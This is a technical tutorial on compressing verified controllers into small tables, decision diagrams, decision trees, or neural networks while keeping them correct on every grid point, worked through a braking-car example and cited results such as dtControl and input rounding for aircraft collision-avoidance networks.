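# Compressing neural network controllers so that they stay correct on every input of a finite grid

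## What a verified controller is and what exact compression must preserve

A controller is a function from the measured state of a system to an action. The state is a short list of numbers, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and the action is what the car does next. Some design methods work on a finite grid of states, in which each variable takes one of a few listed values. They produce a lookup table, which lists the action, or a score for each action, at every grid point. Such a table can come with a proof that the controller meets its specification, the formal statement of what the system must and must not do. It can also be far too large for the controller's computer to store. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory of typical embedded devices at a few kilobytes, and its cruise-control example starts from a table of 418 MB.

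Compression replaces the table with something smaller, such as a decision tree or a small neural network. One wrong grid point can void a verified controller's proof, because the proof covers the original table, so the controller can't trade a few mistakes for memory as most uses of machine learning can. "Exact" compression has more than one meaning, and the amount of memory saved depends a good deal on which one is used.

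### A braking example

The following toy problem has all the parts and is small enough to check by hand. A car approaches a wall. Its distance d is a whole number from 0 to 31 and its speed v is a whole number from 0 to 7, so the grid has 32 × 8 = 256 points. At each step the controller picks either "coast", which keeps v the same, or "brake", which lowers v by one unless it is already 0. Then d falls by the new speed. The car crashes if d drops below 0, and the specification is that it never crashes.

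A car that brakes at every step from speed v covers a distance of (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 before it stops, and no other sequence of actions stops it in a shorter distance. A state is therefore winnable exactly when d ≥ v(v−1)/2. Coasting covers a distance of v and leaves the speed unchanged, so it is safe only when d ≥ v + v(v−1)/2 = v(v+1)/2.

| Speed v | Crash unavoidable | Only braking allowed | Both actions allowed |
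|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | d = 0–31 |
| 1 | none | d = 0 | d = 1–31 |
| 2 | d = 0 | d = 1–2 | d = 3–31 |
| 3 | d = 0–2 | d = 3–5 | d = 6–31 |
| 4 | d = 0–5 | d = 6–9 | d = 10–31 |
| 5 | d = 0–9 | d = 10–14 | d = 15–31 |
| 6 | d = 0–14 | d = 15–20 | d = 21–31 |
| 7 | d = 0–20 | d = 21–27 | d = 28–31 |
| Grid points | 56 | 28 | 172 |

The 200 points in the last two columns form the winning set, the grid points from which the car can still meet the specification. A permissive controller lists every allowed action at each of these points. To run the car, engineers must choose one action per point, a step called determinisation. They usually choose actions that make the resulting controller small to store.

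The smallest correct policy is to brake everywhere, but it is useless because from d = 20 and v = 4 the car stops 14 units short of the wall and stays there. Ashok and colleagues report a similar result with a real model, where determinisation shrinks their 418 MB cruise-control table to a decision tree of three nodes that only slows the car down to its minimum speed. This prevents the car from hitting the one in front but does not serve the secondary aim of staying near it. The target policy for the braking example is therefore "coast whenever allowed". From d = 20 and v = 4, the car coasts three times, brakes twice, coasts once more, brakes twice and stops exactly at the wall.

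### How a table comes to be correct on a grid

The formula d ≥ v(v−1)/2 came from a little algebra, but real systems rarely allow such a derivation. The general method finds the winning set by elimination. It starts with all 256 points and, in each pass, removes every point from which both actions lead either to a crash or to a point already removed, until a pass removes nothing. In the braking example, the passes remove 21, 15, 10, 6, 3 and 1 points, leaving the 200 winnable points. The allowed actions at each remaining point are those that lead to a remaining point. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) computes its safety controllers this way.

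If the system must reach a goal, the computation runs in the other direction. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, start from the goal and repeatedly add every state outside the obstacles from which some input leads only to states already in the set. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) uses similar fixed-point computations for safety, reachability, persistence (eventually staying in a set) and recurrence (returning to a set again and again).

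A real car's state changes continuously rather than jumping between grid points. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) describes the usual way to handle this, which is to replace the continuous system with a finite one, called an abstraction, solve the control problem there, and then carry the controller back to the continuous system. Each grid point in the abstraction stands for a small box of real states, so an action may have several possible successors, and it is allowed only if all of them are acceptable. Because of this requirement, the proof also holds for the real system, where measurements are rounded to grid points before the lookup.

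An abstraction of this type is "sound" but not always "complete", as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms. A controller that works on the abstraction works on the original, but failing to find one on the abstraction does not show that none exists for the original. The winning set and the list of allowed actions therefore depend on the chosen grid. The loss from incompleteness can be small. In a vehicle example with 280 × 60 discrete states and 10 inputs, *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) finds that its sound controller covers almost the largest possible set of states.

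Dynamic programming is the other common source of tables. It scores each action at each grid point by combining the immediate reward or cost with the best score available afterwards. The controller then takes the action with the highest score. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from such a table. These tables are "correct" in a weaker sense. They are optimal for the model and costs that their designers specified, but optimality alone does not prove that the system can never reach a forbidden state.

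Tables from either source grow exponentially with the number of state variables, because a grid with k values for each of n variables has k^n points. Adding two variables with eight values each, say for the slope of the road and its wetness, would take the braking example from 256 points to 16,384. Majumdar and colleagues needed about 275 MB to store the controller for a car model with two state variables and about 47 GB for one with five. Their grids differ in spacing, so these figures don't cleanly measure the growth rate, but neither table would fit on a small chip.

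### The small network and three ways to shrink

A neural network can replace the table because it computes its answer from a formula instead of looking it up. In the networks considered here, each layer works as described in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It takes the vector x from the previous layer, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry, giving ReLU(Wx + b). Each entry of the result is a neuron. The last layer commonly omits the ReLU and gives one score per action.

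For the braking example one can write such a network down without any training. For whole speeds from 0 to 7,

v(v+1)/2 = ReLU(v) + ReLU(v−1) + … + ReLU(v−6).

At v = 4, the sum is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The network gives "brake" a constant score of 0 and "coast" a score of d + ½ minus the sum. The coast score is positive exactly when d ≥ v(v+1)/2, so the network follows the target policy at every winnable point. It needs eight hidden neurons (seven for the sum and one to pass d along) and 23 non-zero numbers. This saves no memory here, because a table of 256 one-bit entries takes only 32 bytes. A network can save memory on large grids, where a formula of roughly fixed size can replace millions of entries, provided that training finds one.

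Three operations do most of the work in the compression of networks.

- Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce a table or a larger model. The training pulls the small model's outputs towards the original's, but it usually stops with some error left.
- Pruning removes weights or whole neurons from a trained network. Engineers often retrain what remains, which alters the surviving weights as well.
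- Weight quantisation stores a network's numbers, and computes with them, in few bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each rounding shifts the scores slightly, and a slight shift can swap two actions whose scores were close.

None of these operations provides a guarantee by itself. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that most network compression techniques have only empirical support. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) start from the same problem in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, where an engineer validates a network, then prunes and retrains it, and wants a proof that the new network still behaves like the old one.

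### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

The empirical evidence is usually a percentage. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, define policy accuracy as the probability that the network recommends the table's action at a grid point drawn uniformly at random. Their grid, for aircraft collision avoidance, has 860,672 points, so even an accuracy of 99.9% would leave about 861 wrong answers. The better of their two networks reached 98.54%, which leaves about 12,600 wrong answers. They judge this accuracy sufficient for practical use.

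The main problem with accuracy is that it gives every grid point the same weight, while the running system visits some points constantly and others never. In the braking example, a controller could follow the target policy everywhere except at d = 0 and v = 1, where it coasts into the wall. It would be right at 199 of the 200 winnable points, or 99.5%, but would crash from all 168 winnable points with v above 0. This is because every moving car under the target policy passes through d = 0 and v = 1, since its speed drops one unit at a time and at speed 1 it coasts until d is 0. A controller that always brakes agrees with the target policy at only 28 of the 200 points, or 14%, but never crashes.

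Random testing cannot establish that a network is correct on all 860,672 grid points. If the network errs at only one of them, a test on 10,000 distinct random points misses the error almost 99 times in 100. Ruling out such an error requires either enumeration, which means running the controller on every grid point and checking each answer, or a proof that covers all the points.

### Five things that compression can preserve

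Enumeration needs something to check against, and there are five candidates.

| What compression preserves | What it demands | Where the claim applies |
|---|---|---|
| Score equality | The same number for every action at every grid point | Grid |
| Action equality | The same chosen action at every grid point | Grid |
| Allowed-action correctness | At every point of the winning set, some action that the permissive controller allows | Winning set, a part of the grid |
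| A stated input-output property | A rule of the form "for inputs in this region, the output is such and such" | Usually a continuous region; the grid alone if the controller rounds its inputs first |
| Closed-loop safety | The system steered by the controller never reaches a forbidden state | Grid for the finite model, continuous space for the physical system |

Score equality implies action equality, provided both controllers break ties for the highest score in the same way. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) calls the two notions strict equivalence and argmax equivalence, and settles ties in favour of the lower index. Action equality does not imply score equality, and for some systems the difference matters. The aircraft controller of Julian and colleagues averages scores over several possible states when its sensors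 are uncertain. Suppose the scores for coast and brake are 1 and 0 in one state and 0 and 2 in another. With equal weights, coast averages ½ and brake averages 1, so the controller brakes. If the first score rises from 1 to 3, the best action in each state stays the same, but coast now averages 1½ and the controller coasts.

Keeping scores close to the original does not guarantee that the chosen actions stay the same. If every score changes by less than ε, the action cannot change wherever the best score leads the runner-up by at least 2ε, but it may change where the lead is smaller. Eleftheriadis and colleagues also point out that such approximate relations need not be transitive. When a network is distilled, then pruned, then quantised, three small deviations can add up to a large one. Exact action equality is transitive, so checking it after each step is enough to show that the final network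 chooses the same actions as the original.

Action equality in turn implies allowed-action correctness, as long as the original controller chose an allowed action throughout the winning set. The converse again fails, because always braking is allowed at all 200 winnable points but differs from the target policy at 172 of them. A compressor that may pick any allowed action has many more functions to choose from and can look for a simple one. Majumdar and colleagues use this freedom, counting an error only at points in the winning set where the network's highest-scoring input is outside the allowed set. Allowed-action correctness does not guarantee a useful controller, so if the car must arrive, the project must either require action equality with a good policy or first delete the useless actions from the permissive table.

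For a safety specification, allowed-action correctness implies closed-loop safety in the finite model. Every allowed action keeps the system in the winning set, which contains no forbidden state, so a system that starts there never reaches a forbidden state. The converse holds only if the system may start anywhere in the winning set and the permissive controller lists every safe action. If the car always starts from d = 31 and v = 4, the target policy visits only 12 grid points. A controller that follows the policy at those points could be wrong at the other 188 winnable points, and the car would still never crash.

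Controllers that must reach a goal need more care. Ashok and colleagues warn that a permissive table may allow an action that leaves the state unchanged, and a determinised controller that always picks this action will never reach the goal. Their remedy is to synthesise the table so that every listed action makes progress. The backward computation of Majumdar and colleagues does this, because for each newly won state it records only the inputs that lead to states won earlier.

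A stated input-output property is separate from this chain. If it concerns the chosen action at grid points and the original table satisfies it, action equality preserves it. Allowed-action correctness may not. For example, the target policy satisfies "coast whenever d is at least 28", but always braking violates it. Satisfying such a property also does not guarantee safety. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, stress that these properties constrain a single run of the network, while safety depends on how the physical system responds and on what the controller does at every later step. The 99.5% controller above always satisfies the rule "at speed 2 or more, brake whenever coasting is not allowed", but it still drives into the wall at speed 1.

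The claims also differ in how much work they take to check. A computer can check score equality, action equality and allowed-action correctness with a finite list of comparisons. In the braking example, score equality takes 512 comparisons (two scores at each of 256 points), action equality 256 and allowed-action correctness 200. The input-output properties that Katz and colleagues prove cover continuous regions with infinitely many inputs, so checking every grid point cannot prove them unless inputs are rounded. Proving closed-loop safety for a physical car also requires the car's dynamics and an argument, like that of Reissig and colleagues, that the finite model accounts for everything the real system can do between grid points.

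## How small an exact table, diagram or decision tree can be made

A neural network is worth using only if it is smaller than the best exact representation that needs no network. That representation is often far smaller than the file the synthesis tool wrote. For example, the 418 MB cruise-control table has about 300,000 lines of roughly 1,400 bytes each, but each line only needs to record which of three actions (decelerate, stay in neutral, accelerate) the car may take in one state.

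### Packed tables and the counting bound

A raw list of state-action pairs includes the state on every line. An indexed table stores only the actions, at positions computed from the states. In the braking example, the entry for distance d and speed v can be stored at position 32v + d, with one bit for "coast" or "brake", so the table takes 256 bits. In general, a table with one of A actions at each of N points takes N × log2(A) bits. A permissive table takes N × A bits, one for each action at each point.

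A table with three bits for each of the cruise controller's 295,615 states takes about 111 kB. If engineers first choose one action per state, they can pack five three-way choices into a byte (3^5 = 243, which fits in 256), and the table shrinks to about 59 kB. Both figures assume that a simple formula numbers the states without gaps; otherwise, the table also needs entries for the gaps. Even so, nearly all of the 418 MB is formatting, so a compression ratio measured against that file overstates what any method achieves.

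No format can store every controller for a grid of N points and A actions in fewer than N × log2(A) bits, because there are A^N such controllers and B bits can represent at most 2^B of them. The braking grid has 2^256 possible two-action controllers, and a 246-bit format can represent at most one in 1,024 of them. The bound holds whatever the bits encode, including network weights. It applies to a class of controllers, and a single controller can be much smaller, since "always brake" takes one line of code. Compression works because engineered controllers are unusually regular, with large regions of neighbouring states that share the same action.

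The bound is lower when several actions are acceptable. If a permissive controller allows m of the A actions at a state, a randomly chosen action is correct with probability m/A. A format that works for every permissive controller with the same number of allowed actions at each state therefore needs at least log2(A/m) bits for that state. In the braking example, only the 28 states where the car must brake contribute to the bound, at one bit each.

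### Entropy coding without losing random access

One kind of regularity is that some actions are much more common than others. If a fraction p of the points takes a given action, that action contributes p × log2(1/p) to the entropy H0. A code that uses only these frequencies needs at least N × H0 bits on average for N points. In the braking example, the target policy, "coast whenever allowed", coasts at 172 points. If "brake" is filled in at the 56 points where a crash is unavoidable, the entropy of the full table is about 234 bits, a saving of only 22 bits. The entropy over the 200 winnable points alone is about 117 bits, so most of the saving comes from leaving the unwinnable points undefined.

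Ordinary entropy coding, such as Huffman coding, gives common actions short codewords and rare actions long ones. Because the codewords differ in length, the program can't calculate an entry's position from its index alone. It must decode every earlier entry or store extra pointers into the data. This is a poor fit for a controller, which looks up one state at a time and has to answer quickly.

A compressed static function avoids most of this overhead. It returns the right value for every key in a given set and an arbitrary value for any other key, so it does not have to store the keys. If the keys are the winning set and the values are actions, the arbitrary values occur only on states outside the winning set, where any action is acceptable. *ε-Cost Sharding* (2025) describes a version with Huffman codes and constant-time lookup. Rosch and Ziegler (2026), in *Consensus for Compressed Static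 Functions*, explain the usual mechanism. A lookup hashes the key to a few positions in a bit array and XORs the bits there to get the first bit of the value's codeword. It then moves every position one place to the right to get the next bit, and repeats this until the codeword is complete. The builder fills the array by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each codeword bit of each key.

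Such codes still use at least one bit per key, so on their own they save nothing in a two-action table. Adding a filter that picks out the most common value removes part of this overhead. Rosch and Ziegler give a construction whose size can be made arbitrarily close to the entropy, but the construction time grows steeply as the size approaches that limit. They report that their implementation is not yet competitive in practice.

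Neighbouring states tend to share an action, but a code based only on action frequencies doesn't use this. *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) exploits this kind of structure by training a model to predict a distribution of values for each key. The method stores a codeword based on that prediction, so a wrong guess takes extra bits but never produces a wrong answer. The paper reports savings of up to one order of magnitude on real data and up to three on synthetic data. A network with an exception table, covered in a later section, uses a similar idea.

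### Binary decision diagrams

Decision diagrams and trees directly use the controller's geometry. A binary decision diagram (BDD) writes each state variable in binary and tests one bit at a time, in the same order on every path. The builder merges identical parts and drops any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place.

The order in which a diagram tests the input bits can greatly affect its size. Consider a controller that acts only when two 8-bit sensor readings are equal. If the diagram alternates between the bits of the two readings, it needs 24 test nodes, because it can check each pair of bits separately. If it tests all bits of the first reading before the second, it needs 765 nodes, because it must keep all 256 possible values of the first reading distinct. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so tools use heuristics that swap neighbouring variables and keep the swaps that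 shrink the diagram.

Variable order matters less in the braking example. With the most significant bits first, the diagram of the target policy has 32 test nodes if it starts with the speed and 27 if it starts with the distance. Even the smaller diagram takes more space than the table. Each of its 27 nodes needs three bits to name its variable and two five-bit pointers, for a total of 351 bits.

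For the cruise controller, Ashok and colleagues report a diagram of 1,448 nodes, the smallest of 20 they built from random initial variable orders. For a table with the same 295,615 states, *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,815 nodes, and *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,115. Variable order explains only part of the spread, because the papers also encode actions and count nodes differently. A single BDD size is therefore weak evidence of how small a diagram could be.

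### How dtControl builds an exact tree

A decision tree tests whole variables instead of bits. Each inner node holds a test such as "v ≤ 4", and each leaf holds an action or a set of allowed actions. The tool dtControl builds such a tree from a controller's table.

1. If all states in the table have the same set of allowed actions, it returns a leaf with that set.
2. Otherwise it goes through the candidate tests and measures how mixed the two resulting parts would be. The usual measure is the entropy of the action sets in each part, weighted by the part's size.
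3. It picks the test with the lowest value, splits the table and repeats the procedure on each part.

On the 200 winnable points of the braking example, the entropy starts at 0.584 bits, because 28 points allow only braking and 172 allow both actions. Of all tests on a single variable, "v ≤ 4" lowers the entropy the most, to 0.501 bits, so it becomes the root of the tree.

The tree is exact because the procedure stops splitting a group of states only when they all have the same action. It can always continue until then, since two different grid points differ in at least one variable and some test separates them. In machine learning this would count as overfitting, which practitioners try to prevent, but here the tree is meant to fit every grid point. The entropy measure affects only the size of the tree, so a badly chosen test can use more memory but cannot make the tree wrong. Regression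 trees, an option for compressing the aircraft table of Julian and colleagues, are not exact because they store approximate scores.

Finding the smallest tree is an NP-complete problem, which the procedure does not solve. At worst, it gives every state its own leaf. For an aircraft controller that Ashok and colleagues tested in 2020, the tree had 456,929 leaves for 2,135,056 states, or about one leaf for every five states. They conclude that trees always beat lookup tables, but they compare the number of paths through the tree with the number of rows in the table, and a row of an indexed table can be much smaller than a tree node. At one byte per action, the indexed aircraft table would take 2.1 MB, while the tree would take 2.3 MB at four bytes per test and one per leaf. For irregular controllers like this one, an indexed table may well be smaller than a tree.

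### Better tests make smaller trees

The smallest tree for the braking example, if each test uses a single variable, has 14 tests. Seven of them separate the eight speeds, and one more at each speed from 1 to 7 compares the distance with v(v+1)/2. A smaller tree is impossible because each leaf covers a rectangle of the grid, and a rectangle that contains forced-brake states at two different speeds also contains a state where the target policy coasts. The tree therefore needs at least seven "brake" leaves. A similar argument shows that it needs at least eight "coast" leaves, and a tree with 15 leaves has 14 tests. Stored compactly, the tree takes about 128 bits, half the size of the table: six for each test, 15 for the leaf labels and 29 for the shape of the tree.

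A decision tree needs far fewer tests when each test can combine variables. Three linear tests are enough, because the car may coast exactly when 2d ≥ 3v − 1, 2d ≥ 9v − 16 and d ≥ 7v − 21 all hold. A single quadratic test, d ≥ v(v+1)/2, is also enough.

The same progression appears in real controllers. For a building with ten rooms and two heaters, Ashok and colleagues' decision tree needed 8,649 leaves with single-variable tests and 67 with linear ones. dtControl finds linear tests by training a simple classifier for each action to separate the states with that action from the rest, then splits on the best one. The classifier can make mistakes because later splits correct them.

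Algebraic tests usually come from an engineer. In the cruise-control case, the tree with simpler tests has 987 nodes, and Ashok and colleagues used algebraic tests to cut it to 11 without giving up any allowed action. One test computes the final distance in the worst case, where the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the controlled car accelerates for one time step and then brakes until both cars reach minimum speed. If that distance is still above the threshold, accelerating is safe. A second test does the same for staying in neutral, and the remaining nodes handle the minimum and maximum speeds. The formula d ≥ v(v+1)/2 comes from the same kind of reasoning, with the car coasting for one step and then braking.

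Node counts understate the size of these trees, since each algebraic test needs code to evaluate it. Building them also requires someone who knows the physics. But people can read the resulting controllers. The team's small cruise-control trees revealed a mistake in the original model, which made the car slow down when the one in front was far away.

### Determinisation and what it can break

A permissive table allows more than one action in some states, which can let a tree builder stop splitting earlier. With dtControl's early stopping, step 1 returns a leaf as soon as all remaining states share at least one allowed action, even if their sets of allowed actions differ. The resulting controller still takes an allowed action in every state of the table, so it keeps any safety guarantee the table has.

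The way the builder makes these choices greatly affects the size of the tree. The next table gives the number of tree nodes in the 2020 experiments of Ashok and colleagues. The last column gives the numbers Ashok and colleagues got with version 2.0 of the tool.

| Controller | States | All allowed actions kept | Random choice | Most frequent action | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 382,737 | 3 | 3 |
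| Ten rooms | 26,244 | 17,297 | 42,155 | 7 | 7 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,347 | 454,587 | 229 | 123 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | no result in 3 hours | 43,195 | 31,499 |

Choosing among each state's allowed actions at random destroys the regularity that the tree depends on, and in three of the four cases the resulting tree has more nodes than the table has states. The "most frequent action" method gives each state the allowed action that is most common in the current part of the table, and recounts after every split. Version 2.0 judges each candidate test by the actions shared by the states on each side of the split. For three states that allow {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {x, y}, ordinary entropy treats the sets as equally different, although the first two states could share a leaf labelled a or b.

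The seven-node tree for the ten-room building has three tests and four leaves. The tests compare only two of the ten room temperatures with 20.625 degrees, so the controller does not need the other eight sensors.

Determinising a controller to get a small tree can produce a useless controller, like the three-node tree for cruise control or the single "brake" leaf that early stopping would return immediately in the braking example. The small tree satisfies the specification as written, but if the specification omits something that matters, the tree is likely to omit it too, because leaving it out can make the tree smaller.

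Determinisation can also prevent a controller from reaching a goal that the specification requires, even if every allowed action changes the state. Suppose a robot moves between rooms A and B, each of which has a door to the other room and a door to the goal. Every door is acceptable because the robot can still reach the goal after going through it. But if the determiniser picks "go to B" in A and "go to A" in B, the robot walks back and forth forever. Reaching a goal depends on the whole sequence of actions, so checking each step separately, which is enough for safety, does not guarantee it. Every listed action must therefore make progress by some fixed measure, such as the number of steps still needed in the worst case.

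### Leaving out states that the system never visits

The newest version of the tool, *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026), no longer requires a correct answer at every grid point. It works with Markov decision processes, models in which an action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the tool returns a tree whose probability of success, or expected reward, from the initial state is within ε of the best possible.

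In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it slides south in 10% of its moves. A decision tree for the full optimal controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out the states that the robot never reaches reduces the tree to 21 nodes with no loss of performance. With ε = 0.001, the tree has only five nodes, and the robot goes up to the border, then right, then down. This route slightly increases the risk of sliding into an obstacle.

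The 21-node tree is exact in a narrower sense than the trees above. It is optimal from the given starting state, but it may be wrong at grid points that are unreachable in the model. If the real robot starts somewhere else, the guarantee no longer holds. This is a good tradeoff when the starting state is known and the model is trusted. Kinská and colleagues check each tree with a model checker before returning it, which also catches choices that would make the controller loop forever.

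Other tools search more thoroughly for small trees. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) look for trees of minimal depth and can also shrink an existing one. On a model with 1.5 million states, they removed 90% of a tree and lost 1% of the optimal performance, so that result is not exact either. Thorough search scales poorly. In the comparison by Kinská and colleagues, dtPaynt, a tool of this type, timed out on most benchmarks. Their own trees were at most half the size of those from the strongest competitor, dtNESt, in 23 of 38 cases.

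### Predicate decision diagrams

Decision trees cannot share parts between branches. If the same sub-decision occurs in ten branches, the tree stores it ten times, whereas a BDD stores it once. Chakraborty and colleagues combine the tests of a tree with the sharing of a BDD in their predicate decision diagrams.

One method starts from a dtControl tree, turns each of its tests into a yes-or-no variable and builds a binary decision diagram (BDD) over these variables. This BDD is often larger than the tree, because all paths must follow the same order of tests. The method then reorders the tests and removes contradictory branches, such as one where the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20. Finally, because the controller's table does not cover every combination of values, the method lets the diagram give any answer outside the table. The result agrees with the table at every listed state.

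| Controller | Binary diagram | Tree | First predicate diagram | Final predicate diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rooms | 1,102 | 8,648 | 1,332 | 344 |
| Cruise control | 2,115 | 493 | 1,091 | 476 |
| Traffic | 4,522 | 6,286 | 11,088 | 2,350 |
| Mutual exclusion (pnueli-zuck) | 59,217 | 85,685 | 1,304,402 | 72,192 |

These figures from Chakraborty and colleagues count only the test nodes, so the cruise-control tree has 493 nodes here and 987 above. Where trees are smaller than binary diagrams, the new diagrams close on average 88% of the gap. Across all 25 controllers, the new diagrams are 16% smaller than trees by geometric mean. That average depends heavily on the ten-room controller, where the diagram is 25 times smaller than the tree. Without that controller the advantage is about 4%, and in nine cases the diagram is larger than the tree, sometimes only slightly. The new diagrams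 are worth trying when the tree has repeated parts, as large trees for many similar components tend to. For the ten-room controller, though, a tree with three tests is enough if the designer needs only one action per state.

### Turning a network into a tree

A ReLU network is itself a decision tree in disguise. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once these states are known for all neurons, every score is a linear function of the input. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision*, use this to convert a network that picks the highest-scoring action into a tree with linear tests. At each node their algorithm applies the first of three rules that fits:

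- If some neuron can be both on and off for the inputs that reach the node, split on that neuron.
- If all neurons are settled but two actions can still have the highest score, split on the difference between the two scores.
- Otherwise one action wins everywhere in the region, and the node becomes a leaf.

In the worked example, a single hidden neuron computes z = ReLU(x), and the three actions score 0.001, 0 and z. The tree first splits on whether x is positive. If x is not positive, action 1 scores highest. If x is positive, either action 1 or action 3 can score highest, so the second split compares x with 0.001. The algorithm solves linear programs to check which cases are possible, so it never creates branches that no input can reach.

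Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every real-valued input, which is a stronger result than proving that they agree on a grid. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree's size grows at most polynomially with the network's width. But the exponent in their bound is the number of inputs times the number of layers, so with four inputs and four layers the bound grows with the 16th power of the width.

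Engineers convert the network to an equivalent tree for verification, and keep the network itself on the device. In two standard control problems, computing the states that the system can reach was up to 21 times faster with the tree for MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, and up to twice as fast for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Analysing all time steps in a single formula was still slow. Even for a MountainCar network with one hidden neuron, it took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps, and for the network's three-leaf tree it took that long beyond 64. For CartPole, the analysis did not get past ten steps with any controller.

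Converting a network into a tree rarely makes it smaller, because a network can reuse each neuron in many regions, while a tree needs a separate branch for each region. Excluding the neuron that only passes the distance along, the three rules in the hand-written braking network give seven splits on speed and seven linear comparisons of the scores. That makes 14 tests, the same number as in the smallest tree that tests one variable at a time.

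## Checking the compressed controller on every input

The hand-written braking network is correct because its weights come from a formula, but engineers have to check a trained network by comparing its output with the table at every grid point. They should write this check before they train anything and keep it unchanged, so that they can compare results each time they add an exception table, prune the network or lower its precision. Writing it first also removes the temptation to excuse errors, since a team that has spent a month on a network with 12 wrong grid points will easily find reasons why those 12 don't matter.

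The check has to settle some questions that are easy to leave vague:

- Which points count? In the braking example this could mean all 256 points or only the 200 winnable ones.
- What is a right answer? It could be the same score, the same action or any allowed action.
- What happens when two scores tie, or when the network returns "not a number", the code for an invalid result? Every "greater than" comparison with that value is false, so a careless search for the highest score may simply return the first action in the list and hide the fault.
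- Which program, on which chip, produces the answers?

For the braking example, the finished check loops over 200 points. At each point, it runs the controller and stops with an error if the permissive table does not list the chosen action. Corrupting one table entry on purpose is a useful way to confirm that the loop reports it.

As with exact decision trees, overfitting does no harm here as long as the network receives only inputs from the grid, because the check covers all of them.

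### A rounding layer in front of the network

Real sensors don't measure in grid points. If the distance sensor in the braking example reads 20.37, a network will compute an action for 20.37, and no entry in the table backs that action up. Jia and Rinard solve this by putting a rounding layer q in front of the network f, so that the controller computes

f(q(x)).

Whatever the sensors report, q(x) belongs to a finite set S, and the network only ever runs on members of S.

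Rounding the measurements turns a question about infinitely many inputs into one about finitely many. Take a property of the form "whenever the measured state x satisfies P, the output satisfies R". The computer collects {q(x) : P(x)}, the rounded versions of all states that satisfy P, then runs f on each and tests R. If every run passes, the property holds for every real-valued measurement. A failed run gives a concrete counterexample. Checking a property takes at most one run per member of S, and a single pass over S can check any number of properties.

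Jia and Rinard round each variable separately, in one of two ways. If the listed values have an even spacing s and start from an offset b, the rule is

q(x) = s × round((x − b) / s) + b.

If the spacing is uneven, q(x) is the listed value nearest to x. For an aircraft speed with the listed values 50, 100, 150 and 200, both rules turn 130 into 150. They can differ outside the listed range. The first formula turns 230 into 250, which is not a listed value, while the nearest-value rule gives 200. An implementation of the first formula therefore has to limit its result to the listed range, or the network will receive inputs that nobody checked.

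The rounding must also leave the table's grid points unchanged, so that q(x) = x for every x in the table. Training then works exactly as it would without the rounding layer, and engineers can add the layer to an existing network. In floating-point arithmetic, q(x) = x can fail because a grid angle such as π/20 has no exact binary form, and the formula may return a number that differs from the table's in the last digit. A safer design has q return positions in a list (say, distance number 14 and angle number 3) and reads the network's inputs from a small table of constants. For the aircraft grid described below, that table has 32 + 41 + 41 + 4 + 4 = 122 numbers.

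The set S can be finer than the table. Adding a midpoint between all neighbouring values of the aircraft grid increases S to about 20 million points, and the network interpolates at the new ones. Engineers can still check input-output properties there, but not action equality, because the table has no entries for the midpoints.

Rounding makes it possible to check the network's behaviour, but the controller then acts on a state slightly different from the real one. A later section covers the separate problem of whether the system stays safe despite this difference.

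### The aircraft experiment

Jia and Rinard tried the method on a collision avoidance controller for aircraft. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (32 values), the angle to it (41), its heading (41) and the speeds of both aircraft (4 each), which gives 860,672 grid points. The controller picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The training data for the original aircraft networks were not available for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated their own table with a modified open-source program.

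They trained a small and a large network and ran each on every grid point using one processor core. For comparison, they checked a single property with ReluVal, a verifier that analyzes the network symbolically, using several cores.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
| Weights, without biases | 10,500 | 61,000 |
| Same action as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
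| Grid points with a different action | about 26,900 | about 12,600 |
| Time to run all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Time to run the 60 points counted for one property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| ReluVal on the same property | 0.622 s | 171 s |

The large network has about six times as many weights as the small one. Enumeration took a little over twice as long on it, while ReluVal took 275 times as long. But ReluVal analyses the network without the rounding layer, for every real-valued input in a region, while enumeration covers only the version that rounds first. Much of the speed-up comes from adding the rounding layer, which makes the controller easier to verify. This is reasonable when the application tolerates rounding, and Jia and Rinard measured only about 2% extra running time for the layer.

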